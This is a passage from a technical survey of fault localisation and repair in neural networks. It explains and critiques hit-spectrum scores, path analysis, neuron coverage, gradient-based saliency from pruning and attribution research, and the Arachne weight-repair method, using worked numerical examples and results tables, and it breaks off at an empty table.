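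The Ochiai score changes even more, from 0.45 with the threshold at 0 to 1.0 at 0.5. At 0.85, the neuron is active in only one of the two failures, and the score falls to 0.71. Tarantula stays at 1.0 because it gives that score whenever the neuron is active in at least one failure and no successes. Above 0.9, the neuron is never active and neither formula is defined.

Using a single threshold for the whole network is also a problem because activations have no natural scale. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In such a network, halving a neuron's incoming weights and constant and doubling its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The activations of the neuron in the example would then be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would go from the most suspicious neuron in the network to one that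 never counts as active. The same rescaling works for the networks in *DeepFault*, which used a variant called leaky ReLU that multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

Setting the threshold at 0 avoids this dependence on scale, since halving a positive number leaves it positive. However, it discards the difference between 0.3 and 0.9, which was all that distinguished the failures from the successes in the example.

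### From single neurons to paths

A neuron can be active without affecting the prediction, for instance if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore selected neurons by their contribution to the prediction before counting them. They also argued that the search should be for a path of neurons through the network, because a fault passes from layer to layer.

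The study measured contributions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score for the predicted category among the neurons that produced it. Suppose the score is 4. One neuron in the last hidden layer has activation 1.5 and a weight of 2 into that category, so its relevance is 3. Another has activation 2 and a weight of 0.5, so its relevance is 1. The procedure then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons of the previous layer in the same way, and continues back to the pixels. Ignoring the constants, the relevances in every layer add up to the original score. A neuron that counts against the prediction gets a negative relevance.

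In each layer, the method keeps the smallest group of neurons whose relevances add up to more than 70% of the score. Hashemifar and colleagues call these neurons critical. In the example, the limit is 2.8, and the first neuron alone exceeds it. The method builds hit spectra with the activation threshold at 0 and scores the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Barinel is the share of a neuron's active runs that fail. The highest-ranked neurons of each layer together form the suspicious path. This last step does not check whether a suspicious neuron in one layer influences the suspicious neurons in the next.

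The networks in the experiment used ReLU, and a neuron with zero activation also has zero relevance. A critical neuron is therefore always active at this threshold, and the scores depend on how the method treats pictures on which the neuron was not critical. The published pseudocode counts all of those pictures as failures, including the ones that the network classified correctly. Taken literally, the pseudocode would mix the two groups that the formulas are supposed to compare, but the program itself may not have this error.

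Hashemifar and colleagues tested the paths on networks with the same layers as those in *DeepFault*, again by creating pictures. Their staged gradient ascent works through the network one layer at a time, raising the activations of the suspicious neurons in the current layer while keeping those in earlier layers active. They also tried single-stage ascent on the suspicious paths and reran *DeepFault* for comparison. The table shows the percentage of created pictures that the networks still classified correctly. All three columns use Tarantula, with 10 neurons for the digit networks and 50 for CIFAR-10; the path method takes that many from each layer.

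| Network | Single neurons | Path, single-stage ascent | Path, staged ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit network | 56.5% | 81.6% | 34.2% |
| Second digit network | 71.9% | 68.4% | 35.1% |
| Third digit network | 80.2% | 74.2% | 30.5% |
| First CIFAR-10 network | 49.5% | 77.7% | 21.3% |
| Second CIFAR-10 network | 57.3% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| Third CIFAR-10 network | 86.4% | 65.2% | 30.6% |

The path method with staged ascent produced the most errors in all six networks, and Hashemifar and colleagues take this as evidence that paths locate faults better than single neurons do. But with single-stage ascent (the middle column), the networks still classified 70% of the pictures correctly on average when the method used suspicious paths, against 67% when it used single neurons. The figure for paths fell to 31% only with staged ascent. The improvement therefore seems to come from a better way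 of creating misleading pictures, not from a better choice of neurons.

Staged ascent also altered the digits more. With ten neurons, the total change per picture was more than twice that in the rerun of *DeepFault*, and the largest change to a pixel was 18% of its range instead of 10%. The experiment did not test randomly chosen paths, so it is unclear how many errors the same procedure would have caused on those.

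The rerun also casts some doubt on the original *DeepFault* results. Exciting the neuron that Ochiai ranked first in the first digit network left 53.7% of the pictures correctly classified, whereas *DeepFault* had reported 16% for the top-ranked neuron and 59% for a random one. The rerun used all 9,631 digits that the network had classified correctly, and the original used only 100, but even with a sample of 100, chance cannot explain so large a gap. The two groups trained their own networks and may have used different thresholds.

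Hashemifar and colleagues put the most emphasis on a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for the path method with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for the best version of *DeepFault*. This rate matches the average, over 18 settings, of the share of misclassified pictures that activated the suspicious path. It cannot be the share of known faults that the method found, because nobody had planted faults in these networks. The high rate means little, because correctly classified pictures evidently activated the path as often. The average among all the created pictures, whether classified correctly or not, was 96.9%.

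Paths of this kind are easy to activate. A picture appears to count as activating a path if it activates a suspicious neuron in each layer, and in the third digit network the method selected 10 of the 20 neurons in every layer. With ten neurons selected, every combination of method and formula scored above 99.9% on the digit networks.

### The comparison with code coverage

Counting active neurons became popular in software engineering through neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. Programmers want high code coverage because a test can't reveal a fault in a statement it never runs, so several tools for testing neural networks generate inputs that activate as many neurons as possible.

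In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined whether higher neuron coverage improves tests. They took existing algorithms that alter inputs to mislead a network and added a term that rewards activating a wider range of neurons. The resulting tests revealed fewer errors, looked less natural and led the networks to favour some categories over others. Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal when generating tests.

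The analogy fails because a neuron below the threshold can still directly affect the result, whereas a program statement that doesn't run cannot. In the threshold example, a reading of 0.3 counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.5, but the next layer still multiplies it by the outgoing weights like any other number. Code coverage also shows which branches of a program's logic the tests have tried, and a network of this kind has no branches.

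Fault localisation can partly avoid this objection, because a suspiciousness score compares a neuron's activity in failures with its activity in successes. That comparison can be informative even if total coverage is not. The layer-wise relevance used by Hashemifar and colleagues also helps exclude neurons that are active but contribute little to the output. The threshold is still a problem for both, as is the confounding that Baah and colleagues described in programs.

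Hashemifar and colleagues in effect defend coverage, provided that it concerns suspicious paths and not all neurons. They report that methods and settings with higher coverage of these paths also had more failures, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 1. But they appear to have correlated the share of all created pictures that activate the path with the share of misclassified pictures that do so. These shares will rise and fall together even if activating the path has no effect on the prediction.

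The accuracy figures from the same experiment suggest the opposite. In the first digit network, with Tarantula and single-stage ascent, increasing the number of suspicious neurons per layer from one to ten raised the coverage of the path from 56% to 100%, but the share of misclassified pictures fell from 75% to 18%. In the third CIFAR-10 network, the pictures that the *DeepFault* rerun created with Ochiai covered the suspicious neurons in every case, yet the network still classified more than 99% of them correctly.

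### Changing weights and counting the effects

Fault localization can avoid thresholds by changing part of the network and recording which predictions change. Metallaxis and MUSE do this for program statements. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies both to neural networks in a tool called deepmufl, which makes 79 kinds of change throughout the network, such as replacing a layer's activation function. It reruns the passing and failing tests on each altered copy, compares the outputs with the original ones, and ranks the layers with a formula such as Ochiai. The tool is meant to find mistakes in a network's design, so a user would correct the program and train again.

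The same calculation could rank individual weights. Suppose altering one weight in the clothing classifier changes the predictions for 40 of the 130 shirts misread as T-shirts and for 25 of the 8,930 correctly classified pictures. With changed predictions in place of active runs, the Ochiai score is 40 ÷ √(130 × 65) = 0.44. A second weight that also changes the predictions for 40 of the misread shirts, but for 400 of the correctly classified pictures, would score only 0.17. Changing the first weight would therefore be less likely to cause new errors.

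According to Kim and colleagues, GenMuNN, a repair method for trained networks, likewise ranks weights by their effect on the predictions. You and colleagues class it as a mutation-based method that uses a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm makes many altered copies of a network, keeps those that perform best, and combines and alters them again over a number of rounds. The ranking can direct the alterations to the weights that affect the predictions most. Unlike a hit spectrum, the ranking applies directly to the weights, which a repair has to change.

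A weight can have a large effect on predictions without being responsible for an error, because many correct predictions may depend on it. A useful ranking therefore has to separate effects on failures from effects on successes, as the Ochiai example does. The effect also depends on the size and direction of the change, since increasing a weight slightly may have no effect while reducing it to zero has a large one.

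The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Altering each of the clothing classifier's 79,400 weights once, and rerunning the 10,000 test pictures each time, would take 794 million predictions, even though the network is tiny by current standards. Backpropagation can estimate the effect of a small change to each individual weight, using one forward and one backward pass per picture to cover all the weights.

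## Scoring neurons and weights by gradients

Gradients use information that a hit spectrum discards. In the clothing classifier, hidden neurons with activations of 0.3 and 0.9 may both count as active, but on the same picture the gradient on the weight into "T-shirt" is three times as large for the neuron at 0.9. If an active neuron has almost no effect on the output, the gradient with respect to its activation is close to zero. One backward pass per picture also gives every weight its own score. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and removing or repairing a weight may require a large change.

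The first gradient-based scores for neurons and weights came from pruning, which removes parts that a network can do without. Researchers later used similar scores to explain predictions, and then to look for the sources of errors.

### From removing a unit to a derivative

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined a neuron's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every neuron. To avoid that, they imagined multiplying each neuron's output by a gate, where a value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and 0 removes its effect on the rest of the network. They used the slope of the error with respect to the gate's value, taken at 1, to estimate the effect of removing the neuron. This slope equals the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the error with respect to that activation,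 so backpropagation can compute it for all neurons together.

The same reasoning works for a weight. If a weight w has gradient g, a small change Δ alters the loss by about g × Δ. Removing the weight means setting it to zero, so Δ is −w, and the first-order estimate is:

change in loss ≈ −g × w

For example, a network with weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.1 and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 3.2. If the target is 1.2, the error is 2, and if the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for w₁ and 2 × 2 = 4 for w₂.

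| Weight | Value | Gradient | Estimated change if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3 | 2 | −6 | −1.5 |
| w₂ | 0.1 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.38 |

The estimate for w₁ is impossible, because a loss of 2 cannot fall by 6 without becoming negative. It is calculated as if the gradient stayed at 2 while w₁ shrank from 3 to 0, but the gradient reaches zero when w₁ is 1, and shrinking w₁ further increases the loss. Removing w₂ changes it by only 0.1, and its gradient falls from 4 to 3.6, so the estimate for w₂ is nearly right.

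The gradient alone ranks w₂ first, while the estimate ranks w₁ first. Each ranking is correct for a different purpose, since lowering w₂ by 0.01 would reduce the loss about twice as much as lowering w₁ by 0.01, but removing w₁ helps more than removing w₂. The repair method Arachne therefore combines the gradient with a separate estimate of how much a weight contributes to the output.

### Curvature, interactions and scale

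Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), improved the estimate with the second derivative of the loss, h, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes:

change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

In the example, h is the square of the weight's input, so it is 1 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. The corrections are +4.5 and +0.02, which bring the estimates to −1.5 and −0.38. These estimates are exact only because this loss is a quadratic function of the weights.

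Le Cun and colleagues then dropped the gradient term because they pruned after training had converged, when the gradient of the average training loss is close to zero. This left a score of ½hw² for each weight. On a digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the sum of these scores predicted the loss well until they had deleted about 800 parameters. The predictions then became less accurate, partly because weights interact. In the example, removing both weights changes the loss by −1.28, while their separate effects add up to −1.88. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Using all the second derivatives for the clothing classifier would mean computing about 6.3 billion of them.

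Dropping the gradient term makes less sense when the aim is to locate faults. After training, the average gradient is close to zero because the gradients of different pictures cancel out, but the gradients of the 130 misread shirts may not cancel one another. A large ½hw² computed on the training data means that the network depends on that weight, which is more a reason not to change it than evidence of a fault.

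Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, returned to the product of gradient and activation. In their convolutional networks, a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the image and produces a map of activations. They averaged the product over each map, then took the absolute value of that average separately for every example, so that positive and negative values from different examples could not cancel.

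To test the score, they removed each of the 4,224 filters of the image network VGG-16, adapted to recognise bird species, and recorded how much the loss changed. Within each layer, they compared the ranking of filters by loss change with the ranking by each score, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Gradient times activation reached 0.73, Optimal Brain Damage 0.59, mean activation 0.56 and the size of the weights 0.27. Across all layers together, gradient times activation fell to 0.14 because the typical size of the scores differs between layers. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer raised the correlation back to 0.73.

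The rescaled product did not have this advantage in AlexNet, an older network trained on the large image collection ImageNet. Across all layers, it reached 0.55, while Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 and even the size of the weights reached 0.67.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation also solves the problem of arbitrary scale that thresholds and gradients alone have. The rescaling described earlier halves a ReLU neuron's activation without changing any prediction. It also doubles the gradient with respect to that activation, so the product stays the same.

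### Attributing a prediction to hidden neurons

Pruning scores estimate a neuron's effect on the loss over a whole dataset. To explain particular predictions, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, let the user choose both the output and the inputs. Their internal influence is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to a neuron's activation, averaged over the chosen inputs. It differs from an influence function, which estimates the effect of training examples. The output can be the difference between two categories' scores. For the clothing classifier, one could subtract the "shirt" score from the "T-shirt" score and average the gradient of the result over the shirts misread as T-shirts. A positive value would mean that raising the neuron's activation pushes these pictures further towards the wrong answer.

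Leino and colleagues tested the measure on a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG-16. For each of five ImageNet categories, they kept the neurons with the most influence on that category, positive or negative, and set the others to zero. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws, compared with 71% when they kept neurons selected by influence and 21% when they kept neurons selected by average activation. The ranking was the same for the other four categories. In each case, they had searched for the number of neurons that gave the best result. The experiment is good evidence that influence selects neurons relevant to a category better than activation does, but not that the neurons they switched off were defective, since the network may need them to recognise other categories.

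*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that internal influence can also have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes −x and passes the result straight to the output, then raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the neuron's contribution is negative. But internal influence is positive, because the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron is always +1 and the measure does not include the direction in which the neuron's activation moved.

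### Saturated and inactive neurons

A gradient can be zero even though the input matters, a problem known as saturation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates it with the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0.

An inactive ReLU neuron causes a similar problem. If its weighted sum is negative, its activation is zero and stays zero when the sum changes slightly. The gradients on all its incoming and outgoing weights are then zero. If the clothing classifier misclassified a shirt because a neuron that should have responded to the collar stayed inactive, the gradients on that picture would give all the neuron's weights a score of zero, and scores based on hit spectra would miss the fault too.

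Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, responded to saturation with integrated gradients. The method compares the input with a baseline, such as a black picture, and follows a straight line from one to the other. At points along the line, it computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. The score of a feature is:

(input value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

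In the example with F, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). With several features, the scores add up to the total change in the output.

Averaging the gradient along a path would also correct the earlier estimate for w₁. As the weight goes from 3 to 0, its gradient falls steadily from 2 to −1, with an average of 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −1.5, the true effect. But every weight would need its own path and series of backward passes, which would lose the main practical advantage of gradients.

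Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons with a measure called conductance. At each small step from the baseline to the input, they multiply the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation, then sum these products over the path. The neuron that computes −x gets a conductance of −1, which has the right sign. Within a layer, the conductances add up to the change in the output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that a neuron's total conductance is equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so it can be calculated with less computation. A neuron that stays inactive along the whole path still gets zero, so this method could also miss the silent collar neuron.

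Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four ways of scoring filters in the image network Inception. For the top ten filters of each of 100 images, they correlated the filter scores with the drop in the predicted category's score when they removed each filter on its own. They also used each scoring method to select filters for small classifiers that had to distinguish five categories.

| Score | Correlation with effect of removal | Accuracy with five selected filters, four tasks together |
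|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% |

In this experiment, a filter's activation alone gives almost no information about the effect of removing it. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. Removing an average of 3.7 filters chosen by conductance was enough to change the prediction, whereas removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

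### Parameter-space saliency

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) applied gradients directly to misclassified inputs. They called the result parameter-space saliency, by analogy with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction.

The calculation starts with one image that the network gets wrong and computes the absolute gradient of the loss on that image with respect to every weight, using the correct label. The image must come from outside the training set, because gradients on training images are near zero after training. The calculation then averages these magnitudes over the weights of each filter. Finally, it standardises each filter's average by subtracting that filter's mean over a large set of other images and dividing by the standard deviation.

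The last step, standardisation, matters because early filters have large gradients on almost every image. Suppose that an early filter has a mean gradient of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a value of 0.35 on the failing image. Another filter has a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a value of 0.06. The early filter has the larger raw gradient, but the standardised scores are 0.5 and 4, so the second filter ranks first. Standardisation also removes the effect of rescaling a filter's weights, which would multiply its value, mean and standard deviation by the same number.

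In the main experiment, Levin and colleagues took every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified. For each image, they ranked the network's filters by saliency and switched some off. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered the network's confidence in the wrong category by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and no effect for the 100 least salient. Switching off about 30 of the most salient filters, roughly 0.1% of the total, corrected the most images (12%). For every number of filters up to 100, switching off random ones corrected fewer images than switching off the most salient.

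Switching off the salient filters corrects more errors than switching off random ones, but 88% of the errors remain. The random filters came from the whole network, while the salient filters of misclassified images lie mostly in the deeper layers, so drawing the random filters from the same layers would have been a stricter control. Each image had its own list of filters, so the experiment did not produce a single repaired network whose new errors could be counted.

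In a second experiment, Levin and colleagues changed filters instead of removing them. They took a single gradient step on a misclassified image, updating only selected filters. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the network, corrected the same percentage of such images as updating the whole network. They scaled up the steps for random and least salient filters, whose gradients are smaller, to keep the comparison fair. But a step of a given length reduces the loss more where the gradient is larger, so the design still favored the most salient filters.

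The effect on other images is more informative. For each image they had tuned on, the researchers searched a separately collected test set for the ten misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles. Tuning the salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than tuning random filters did. The network had often made the same mistake on the neighbours as on the original image, such as taking beagles for basset hounds. But because the search included only misclassified images, it could not show whether tuning damaged correct predictions. *Where do Models go Wrong?* reports in its appendix that tuning did introduce new errors, but does not give a break rate.

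They also traced salient filters back to the pixels that most affected them. ResNet-50 gave one photograph of a great white shark a probability of 78% for "killer whale" and 4% for the shark. For the top ten filters, these pixels showed a seal and a boat. With the seal covered, the model still predicted "killer whale", at 53% against 12% for the shark. With the boat covered too, it correctly predicted the shark, at 44% against 24%. Pasting the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. These edits give good evidence of what triggered the error, but they don't establish which filters should change.

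### Whether sensitivity amounts to responsibility

Levin and colleagues conclude that the salient filters are responsible for the misclassification, but the gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change affects the loss. The small network with two weights shows the difference. Its output of 3.2 should have been 1.2, and either weight could correct it alone, by lowering w₁ from 3 to 1 or w₂ from 0.1 to −0.9. If the network must also keep its correct output of 3 for the inputs (1, 0), only w₂ is safe to change. If it must instead keep its correct output of 0.1 for the inputs (0, 1), only w₁ is safe to change. The gradients on the failing input are 2 and 4 in both cases, so they are not enough to determine which weight to repair.

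Several of Levin and colleagues' results fit this reading. Switching off the salient filters of correctly classified images also lowered the network's confidence on those images, so an image's salient filters evidently include ones that matter for its classification, whether right or wrong. The researchers also searched for the small change to all the weights that would raise or lower the loss most. On average, 95% of the 100 filters with the highest saliency were also among the 100 that this search changed most. Saliency ignores the sign of the gradient, so a high score marks a filter where a small change could raise the loss as easily as lower it.

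They also found that misclassified images had higher saliency on average than correctly classified ones, and they take this as support for their view that salient filters are malfunctioning. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as in the shirt example, the gradient depends on the gap between the predicted probability of the right category and 1, which is usually much larger when the prediction is wrong. Backpropagation carries the effect of this gap to every layer, so an error would raise gradients throughout a network even if no filter were defective. The gap probably also helps explain why 89% of the nearest neighbours of correctly classified images were themselves correctly classified, compared with 11% of the nearest neighbours of misclassified images.

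As with altering weights one at a time, a score would have to take the positive inputs into account to measure responsibility more closely. Standardisation partly does this by comparing a filter with its usual behaviour on other images, but it doesn't check whether a particular change would preserve the correct predictions.

### Later tests of gradient-based selection

Later studies have mostly tested related scores, on layers, neurons or weights, with mixed results. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used gradients to find neurons behind memorised training images, including ones with wrong labels. The method picks the neuron that seems most important for a prediction, sets it to zero and repeats until the prediction changes. It uses gradients only to choose the neurons, and tests their effect by setting them to zero. For more than 90% of the memorised examples, zeroing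 fewer than ten neurons was enough to change the prediction, while ordinary examples needed many more. The neurons were scattered over several layers.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, objected that a gradient at one point does not capture the effect of the several steps in a repair. They trained a second network to choose which weights to update, and judged each choice by the result after a series of gradient steps. For training data, they pasted small patches of one image into another, so they did not need to collect real failures. They report the best balance on their benchmark between correcting similar errors and leaving unrelated predictions unchanged. Learning the selection takes much more computation than one backward pass.

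In 2026, Pasichnyk withdrew his earlier claim that gradients on errors show which layers to retrain. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) had ranked seven groups of layers in ResNet-18 by the size of their gradients on misclassified CIFAR-10 images. Retraining the top three groups reduced the 453 test errors by 7. Pasichnyk then retrained every possible set of three groups, 35 in all. The set selected by gradient size came 11th, no better than expected from a random choice.

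The ranking was of some use. Sets that included the top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while sets without it added 1.4. Three sets made up largely of low-ranked groups did the most damage, adding 13 to 20 errors. Pasichnyk concludes that the gradients are better for identifying what to leave alone than for finding the best place for a repair. All these differences are small, at most about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the experiment used one trained network. It also ranked whole layers by raw gradients, without the standardisation that Levin and colleagues use. The same three groups ranked highest in a network trained with a different optimiser, which made 647 errors instead of 453. This may mean that the ranking reflects the architecture more than the particular errors, although Pasichnyk at first took it as a strength of the method.

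In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested SalUn against a random control, which many studies leave out. SalUn is a method for making a network forget a category by updating only the weights with the largest gradients on that category's images. The researchers compared it with updating an equal number of random weights and with updating all the weights, keeping everything else the same. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three versions left statistically equivalent amounts of information about the category inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the category remained about 52 percentage points more recoverable than in a network trained without it.

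Habbati and colleagues explain this by how the gradients are distributed across layers. On CIFAR-10, the last layers held about 92% of the squared gradient norm before any selection, so all three versions made most of their changes there. The selected weights were also largely the same whichever category the network was meant to forget. Levin and colleagues introduced standardisation to deal with this kind of overlap, but SalUn does not use it. The result is also weaker evidence about very small selections, because the masks seem to have covered about half of the weights. A random mask of that size would include about half of the salient weights.

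*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) gives gradients a more limited role. It examined a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, a set of components that earlier researchers had identified as carrying out one task. The circuit did not reproduce many of the full model's errors. To find the missing components, the study used gradients to shortlist attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words, at particular positions in the text. It then switched each candidate on or off and measured the exact effect. Adding selected heads made the circuit reproduce substantially more of the model's errors, while its correct answers stayed largely the same.

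## Combining gradients with a weight's contribution: Arachne and its successors, 2019 to 2026

A weight with a steep gradient may contribute little to the output, so Arachne gives each weight two scores, one for its gradient and one for its contribution. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced the method, and Sohn and colleagues published a substantially revised version in 2022. Arachne's results for the clothing classifier, given earlier, come from the revised version. Later methods in this family mostly keep the two scores and change either how they select weights or how they search for new values.

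### Gradient loss and forward impact

The gradient loss of a weight is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, ignoring its sign. The forward impact estimates how much the weight contributes to the network's output. Suppose a weight w carries the activation a of one neuron into neuron j of the next layer. The 2022 version computes:

forward impact = (a × w ÷ sum of all such products entering neuron j) × gradient of the output with respect to neuron j

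The fraction is the weight's share of the input to neuron j, and the gradient measures how strongly neuron j affects the output.

In the earlier example with two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.1 receive the inputs 1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its input gives 3 and 0.2, which add up to the output of 3.2. Their shares of this sum are 3 ÷ 3.2, about 0.94, and 0.2 ÷ 3.2, about 0.06. Both weights feed directly into the output neuron, so the last factor is 1 and the forward impacts are also 0.94 and 0.06. w₁ therefore contributes far more to the wrong output, although w₂ has the larger gradient, 4 compared with 2.

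Without the division, the forward impact of a weight entering an active ReLU neuron would be the weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Pruning methods use the same product, with the loss in place of the output, to estimate the effect of removing a weight. The division can distort this estimate. If products of 5 and −4.9 enter a neuron, their sum is 0.1 and the first weight's share is 50. If the products are 5 and 0.1, its share is 0.98. Removing the first weight changes the neuron's sum by 5 in both cases.

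Arachne computes both scores on the negative inputs and again on an equal number of randomly chosen positive inputs. It then combines the two results for each score:

combined score = score on negative inputs ÷ (1 + score on positive inputs)

Like the hit-spectrum formulas, this ratio should favour weights that matter more for failures than for successes. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the ratio less sensitive to the positive inputs when their gradient losses are small. Suppose two weights both have a gradient loss of 0.05 on the negative inputs, while on the positive inputs one has 0.001 and the other 0.04. Their combined scores are 0.0500 and 0.0481, so a fortyfold difference on the positive inputs changes the result by less than 4%. Gradients on correctly classified inputs are usually small, so the positive inputs may have little influence on this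 half of the localisation.

Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front of the two scores instead of adding the scores together. A weight is on the front if no other weight scores higher on both. In the example, w₁ has the higher forward impact and w₂ the higher gradient loss, so both are on the front. A third weight with a gradient loss of 1.5 and a forward impact of 0.5 would not be, because w₁ scores higher on both.

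Even with a positive input added, both w₁ and w₂ stay on the front. Suppose the network must keep its correct output of 3 for the inputs (1, 0), so that only w₂ is safe to change. Here w₁ supplies the whole output and has a forward impact of 1, which lowers its combined forward impact from 0.94 to 0.47, still well above that of w₂. Because the output is right, both gradients are zero and the combined gradient losses remain 2 and 4. Only the later search for new values can reveal that changing w₁ would spoil the correct output.

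The Pareto front contained an average of 7.6 of the clothing classifier's 79,400 weights, but this is not an estimate of how many weights are responsible for the errors, because the front would be small even if the two scores were unrelated. It would then contain about 12 weights on average, and multiplying the number of weights in the classifier by ten would add only two or three more.

### From the last layer to the whole network

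The 2022 version changed almost every step:

| | 2019 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights considered | Those entering the output layer | Those in all layers |
| Shortlist before the front | The 20 highest gradients per negative input | None |
| Forward impact | Activation × weight | Share of the neuron's input × the neuron's effect on the output |
| Positive inputs used to locate weights | None | As many as there are negative inputs |
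| Search for new values | Particle swarm optimisation | Differential evolution |

Sohn and colleagues at first restricted the method to the last layer because they expected changes in earlier layers to spread more widely through the network. They acknowledged that the best repair might combine weights from early and late layers.

Both versions search for new values for the selected weights and leave the others unchanged. A candidate repair is a list of values, one for each selected weight. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves towards its own best list so far and the best list found by any candidate. Differential evolution takes the difference between two candidates, multiplies it by a number between 0.5 and 1, and adds the result to a third. If three candidates give a weight the values 2, 1 and 3 and the multiplier is 0.5, the new value is 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 1. The new list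 replaces an old one if it performs at least as well.

Both searches draw their starting values at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in that layer, rather than starting from the trained values. An unusually large weight will therefore probably start much smaller, so the first candidates may act more like removing the weight than adjusting it.

A fitness function measures how good each candidate is. In the 2022 version, an input scores 1 if the repaired network classifies it correctly and 1 ÷ (1 + loss) if not. The fitness is the sum of the scores of all positive inputs plus, by default, ten times the sum for the negative inputs. A misclassified shirt with a loss of 1.20 scores 0.45, so correcting it adds 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 to the fitness. Misclassifying a previously correct input with the same loss lowers the fitness by only 0.55. With the default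 weighting, the search can therefore accept up to about ten new errors for each one it corrects.

### Planted faults with large and small effects

Sohn and colleagues also ran the planted-fault test described at the start on two other networks, where Arachne's advantage over gradients alone was smaller than on the clothing classifier. On clothing, the area under the ROC curve was 0.9945 for Arachne and 0.9237 for gradients alone. On CIFAR-10, the areas were 0.9947 and 0.9880. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, both methods ranked the planted weight almost perfectly, with areas of 1.0000.

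The planted weight changed predictions for an average of 0.17% of test images on the clothing classifier, 0.61% on CIFAR-10 and 4.94% on the traffic signs, so forward impact helped most where the fault had the smallest effect. Sohn and colleagues consider this encouraging because they expect single weights to matter less in natural errors.

The test probably favours Arachne over gradients alone, besides favouring any score that uses gradients. The added noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and trained weights in a layer with hundreds of inputs are usually much smaller than that. The altered weight would then be unusually large, and forward impact is proportional to a weight's size. The score therefore partly matches the way the fault was made, as with Metallaxis and MUSE on artificial software faults.

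### Located weights against gradients and random choice

In the 2019 experiments on natural errors, Arachne was tested in 30 attempts to correct one misclassified image. It succeeded in 63% on a traffic-sign network and 37% on a CIFAR-10 network. Selecting weights by gradient alone succeeded in 27% and 20% of attempts, and random selection never succeeded. The comparison was uneven, though, because the two baselines could change only as many weights as there were images to correct, which here meant one, while a Pareto front can contain several.

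In 2022, Sohn and colleagues gave all three methods about the same number of weights: 12 for CIFAR-10, 8 for the clothing classifier and 14 for the traffic signs. Each of 30 runs targeted a random tenth of the misclassified test images. The table also gives the share of all misclassified images, targeted or not, that were classified correctly after the repair, and the net change in correct predictions.

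| Network | Weights chosen by | Targeted errors repaired | All errors repaired | Break rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
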